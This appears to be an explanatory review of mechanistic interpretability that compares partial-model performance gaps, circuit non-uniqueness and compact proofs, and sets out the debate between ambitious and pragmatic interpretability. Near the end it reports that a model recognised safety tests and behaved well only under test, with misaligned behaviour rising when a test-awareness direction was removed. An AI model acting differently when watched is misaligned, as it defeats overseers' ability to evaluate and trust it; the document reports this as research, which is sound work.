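Each of the seven cases below is an attempt to run parts of a model whose function researchers had identified. Their scores can't be ranked against each other, because the experiments differ in how much of the model stays on, which texts they cover and what counts as zero.

| Case | Parts that run | Who or what understands them | Texts | Floor | Result |
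|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Bergen, bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B | 1.4 million weights and the embeddings | Researchers chose the behaviour, but nobody has explained the weights | General web text | None | Correlation of 0.959 with bigram surprisals |
| Redwood Research, induction in a two-layer model | The whole model, with restricted inputs to two heads | Researchers, through a written hypothesis | Web text, at tokens where induction tends to help | The same model with both heads reading a random text | 35% of the heads' benefit, rising to 89% after repairs |
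| Wang and colleagues, indirect objects in GPT-2 small | 26 heads and all the MLP layers | Researchers, for the heads only | Template sentences about two people | No preference between the two names | 87% of the logit difference |
| Mondorf and colleagues, joined circuits | Activations from two learned masks | Nobody, as each mask has only a task label | Strings of symbols to edit | None | Swap and repeat: 84% and 0% accuracy together, 94% and 86% alone |
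| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse circuits | Single neurons, attention channels and weights | Researchers, for three circuits | Python tasks with two possible answers | None | Loss of 0.15 nats, which the researchers set in advance |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder | Latents in place of all MLP layers, with ordinary attention | Researchers name latents for one prompt at a time, but attention is unexplained | Varied text, at tokens the original got right with under 80% confidence | None | Same top token as the original 50% of the time |
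| Paulo and Belrose, written descriptions | One MLP layer run from sentences, with the rest unchanged | One language model wrote the sentences and another applied them | General text | The layer's output set to zero | About the same loss as the floor |

The 89% for induction and the 87% for indirect objects measure different things. The induction figure is a share of 0.053 nats, so the missing 11% is only about 0.006 nats per prediction. The indirect-object figure is a share of the difference between two logits, so it can't be converted into nats of loss on ordinary text.

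For the weight-sparse figure, the researchers fixed the loss and measured the size of the circuit, so the figure isn't a finding about the gap. The bigram figure isn't one either, because it compares the subnetwork with word-pair statistics instead of the full model.

The closest thing to a common unit for the performance gap is the amount of training that would give the same loss as the model with the substitute in place. Paulo and Belrose's simulated layer, which replaced one MLP layer in Pythia 160M, gave the loss of a checkpoint 10–15% of the way through training. The figure was 10% for OpenAI's autoencoder, which was applied at one point in GPT-4's residual stream, and 11.8% for the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which covered all 24 of its model's attention and MLP matrices. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the substitutions covered different parts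 of the models and the losses were converted differently. The GPT-4 figure comes from a scaling curve, while the other two come from unfinished checkpoints. An unfinished checkpoint usually has a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to end at that point, so comparing a substitute with unfinished checkpoints makes it look better.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. The 35% and 89% in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* use the same floor and the same tokens, so the rise between them reflects better hypotheses. Chang and Bergen's target requires ordinary text, a whole model and parts that people understand, and no experiment in the table combines all three.

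### Three sources of a gap

A partial model can perform worse than the full model because researchers haven't found some of the circuits, because they have described the known circuits too loosely, or because removing the rest of the model disrupts circuits that would otherwise work. Each problem needs a different remedy, and researchers can't tell from the total gap which one is responsible.

One way to separate them is to repair the partial model in steps. Suppose it runs from descriptions and has a loss of $L_{\text{described}}$. Researchers first replace each description with the real part it describes, which gives $L_{\text{real}}$. They then supply those parts with the inputs they would receive in the full model, which gives $L_{\text{inputs}}$. The gap splits into three terms:

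$$L_{\text{described}}-L_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{described}}-L_{\text{real}})}_{\text{loose descriptions}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{real}}-L_{\text{inputs}})}_{\text{lost interactions}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{inputs}}-L_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing circuits}}$$

For example, if the losses were 4.2, 3.9, 3.5 and 3.2 nats, the terms would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 nats. The split is only approximate because parts can combine like AND or OR gates, and repairing them in a different order could then give different shares.

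Paulo and Belrose's experiment comes closest to isolating the part of the gap caused by loose descriptions, because they measured the loss with the transcoder's real activations as well as with simulated ones. In a version with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, the autoencoder alone reduced the model's performance to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data, so that part of the gap doesn't come from the descriptions. Without rescaling, the model also tolerated little imprecision. When Paulo and Belrose mixed real and simulated latents, they couldn't simulate even 20% of them without hurting the model's performance.

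Researchers can test for lost interactions by keeping the circuit fixed and restoring signals from the full model at connections outside it. Geng and colleagues did this to correct misleading faithfulness scores. Their smallest successful repairs restored signals at a median of 17 connections, all leading into one component. The repairs also worked in 49 of 50 cases where the original test had used activations from real prompts as replacement values, so even realistic values can disrupt a circuit.

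As a further control, researchers could replace each restored signal with a constant to help interpret such a repair. If the circuit still works, it needed only normal operating conditions, such as the usual scale for layer normalisation. If it works only with the signal from the current prompt, the connection carries information that another part of the model computed. That part is then a missing circuit, even though the formula counts its effect as a lost interaction.

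Interactions also make it hard to predict the gap from experiments on the full model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that when researchers remove a single attention head, later parts of the model often compensate, across ordinary training text. This compensation is imperfect and noisy. Perhaps 30% of it comes from the change in the layer-normalisation divisor, and some comes from MLP neurons that normally erase the outputs of earlier parts. The damage from removing a head can therefore understate what the head contributes directly.

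To find missing circuits, researchers could make the other two repairs first, then break down the remaining gap by token and look for clusters, such as dates or closing quotation marks. They could then search the full model for parts that help with one cluster and compare them with an equal number of random parts. If a small set of parts closes the gap on dates and changes little elsewhere, it probably contains a circuit that nobody had included. If the gap shrinks slowly whichever parts they add, that would suggest the missing ability is spread across the model.

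### A small gap without understanding

The full model has no gap to itself, yet nobody understands it, so a small gap is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation leaves out much of the model. Even then, a search can produce a small gap by choosing what to leave out. For example, pruning found neat circuits for a nonsense task, and learned masks over random weights reproduced bigram predictions almost as well as masks over trained weights.

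*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. The researchers trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its circuits alone and found 85 that gave the correct output for every input.

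Those 85 circuits also had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers treated neurons as logic gates and looked for thresholds that would turn their activations into zeros and ones. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

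A stricter test gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. An algorithm passed if changing the neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the matching step affected the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks.

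Some of these explanations are compatible, since the full network contains all 85 circuits and some of them may do the same work in parallel. The AND and OR interpretations of a neuron conflict more directly, but it is better to describe the neuron as adding its inputs. Some of the ambiguity comes from treating every neuron as a logic gate.

Researchers can check whether different reasonable methods lead to the same circuit, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the edges found in either. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. The most common statement (41%)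 placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers.

The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, the two share only 1% of their combined edges. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than by chance, so they were not all equally good copies of the model. The study is therefore better evidence that the method shapes the result than that GPT-2 small has thousands of correct explanations.

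*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which EAP-IG circuits also changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Checking several scores doesn't guarantee picking the better circuit. In about 8% of the comparisons that Geng and colleagues made between automatically found circuits in ordinary language models, the circuit that did worse on new prompts scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference.

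Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This position is reasonable for someone who needs a working part for a rebuilt model. It is riskier for someone who wants to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested prompt may differ on those inputs. For that purpose, correct predictions of how the full model behaves on new inputs, like those from the bracket-counting circuit, are much stronger evidence than a small gap.

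### A large gap despite understanding

A partial model could have a large gap even if researchers understood every mechanism in the full model, because much of what a language model learns is facts. Suppose a model has stored a million facts, and it uses the second most common half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that researchers know exactly how the model stores and retrieves these facts, but have copied only the 10,000 most common into their partial model. Those would cover 68% of the occasions that require a fact, and the partial model would lack the fact on the other 32%.

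If one token in ten depends on such a fact and each missing fact adds 5 nats to the loss on its token, the gap is $0.1 \times 0.32 \times 5 = 0.16$ nats. For a full model with a loss of 3.2 nats and a scaling curve with $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $b = 0.15$, that is equivalent to losing about half the training compute. The gap would be this large even though the researchers fully understood how the model recalls facts.

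A partial model may perform worse than the full model only because it lacks some stored facts. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the partial model access to all the full model's stored facts, without having to read those facts themselves. If the gap closes, the partial model was missing facts rather than mechanisms. Without such a test, researchers could attribute anything they have failed to explain to a long tail of facts. The explanation also fails if the tail consists of thousands of small heuristics that work in different ways. Understanding one heuristic would then do little to explain the rest, and the gap would reflect ignorance of how the model works.

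Small errors can also compound, as they did when the cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLP layers together. Researchers can check for this by replacing one layer at a time. If each replacement alone lowers performance slightly but replacing all the layers together lowers it a lot, the individual descriptions may be nearly right. They are still not accurate enough to rebuild the model, so the gap remains a fair measure of the distance from that goal.

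### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid partial models altogether. They use an explanation to prove that the full model is at least a certain percentage accurate. The explanation then gets two scores, one for how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and one for how much computation the proof takes. In symbols, the proof establishes that

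$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(\mathcal{M}(t))\big] \ge b$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a number computed from the model's weights.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to each of the others by about 3.4. Given 40, 39, 39 and 39, the head therefore puts about 53% of its attention on 40. With 35s in place of the 39s, it puts more than 99% there.

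A proof that uses no understanding of how the model works requires running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The other proofs require checking fewer cases because they use the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
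| The same, but take the worst case of each component separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The third doesn't check what each number far below the largest contributes, because the head almost ignores those numbers. The last guarantee is so low because its proof adds up worst cases that can't occur together. For example, one component may do the most damage when a certain number is 5, and another when that same number is 60.

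The proof must assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, in contrast to ablation with zeros or averages. This closes several loopholes in measuring a gap. An explanation in which everything matters gives a perfect guarantee but an extremely long proof, while an empty explanation gives a short proof that guarantees nothing. Researchers have no floor to choose, and a pruned circuit that performs well by luck does not help them because the guarantee covers the full model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares standards for judging explanations, credits the method with testing accuracy and simplicity together.

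The scores were also higher when the explanation was better. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy for models that fit this assumption more closely.

Compounding errors are the main obstacle to compact proofs. Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention pattern one by one, introducing a small error each time. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't build up. If so, a compact proof can fail even when researchers have understood the algorithm correctly. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would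 give up some of the certainty that makes the method attractive.

The method could in principle apply to language modelling, since it needs only a little extra work to cover log-loss instead of accuracy. But the models studied lack MLP layers and layer normalisation, and the researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. A useful guarantee for even a small language model still seems far off.

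### Whether to aim for completeness

Some researchers doubt that closing the gap is the right goal. Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the parameter-decomposition study, has described wanting something simpler, a sketch of Python code that a person could write by hand and that could hold a conversation. Bushnaq compared understanding GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar trying to understand a Toyota Corolla. The scholar would first need to learn how a combustion engine works, and a list of every plate and cable would not help with that. By this standard, a crude program that could hold a conversation would be a great success even if it performed far worse than GPT-4.

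One reply was that no such program may exist. A short program might come close but explain disappointingly little, while an explanation that illuminated the model might be tremendously complex. A second was to ask how much performance the program could lose and how many lines it could have, since without those limits nobody could tell whether an attempt had succeeded. A third was to suggest rewriting a tiny model trained on children's stories. A one-layer version with 21 million parameters already writes grammatical English, although its stories repeatedly become incoherent. Such a model would be a sensible first target, but it may consist mostly of word-pair and word-triple statistics and reveal little about larger models.

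In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends the aim to "fully understand how neural networks work". Gao gives two main reasons. Understanding can distinguish between hypotheses that look the same from outside, for example when asking whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. It is also more likely to carry over to future models than a fix that works for unknown reasons.

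Gao argues that the field can measure its progress without a precise definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and check whether the model still performs well. Gao concedes that "the strongest metrics we can come up with give a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique, so researchers have to use weaker metrics. Gao takes this as a reason to reward rigour and keep making the tests stricter. Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, though Gao admits that complete understanding "might not even be possible".

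A commenter on the essay thought complete understanding was impossible because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. In the commenter's view, answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter added that backup heads and negative heads make even strong informal arguments difficult, and that anyone who settles for such arguments is doing something close to pragmatic research anyway.

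The objection about hidden structure also applies to average loss. Suppose a model behaves strangely on one token in a million, and the partial model's loss there is 10 nats higher because it lacks that behaviour. This adds only 0.00001 nats to the gap. Researchers could close almost the entire gap and still miss the kind of behaviour that Gao most wants to detect. A worst-case test would be better at detecting it, but existing explanations fail such tests badly.

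Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that recovered more of the loss, but did not learn what the improvement was worth. The team asks, "And what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It wants to judge even ambitious work by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

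Such tasks gave the team clearer answers. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Its main positive example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk about the change of course, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for tasks with objective results.

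The team's question about non-zero error is a fair criticism of recovered shares. Training equivalents partly address it by matching the error to that of a weaker model, but they don't show what anyone can do with the explanation. Success on a task can't replace the gap as a measure of completeness, because the Sonnet experiment worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. The team considers complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want that work to stop, but it thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.
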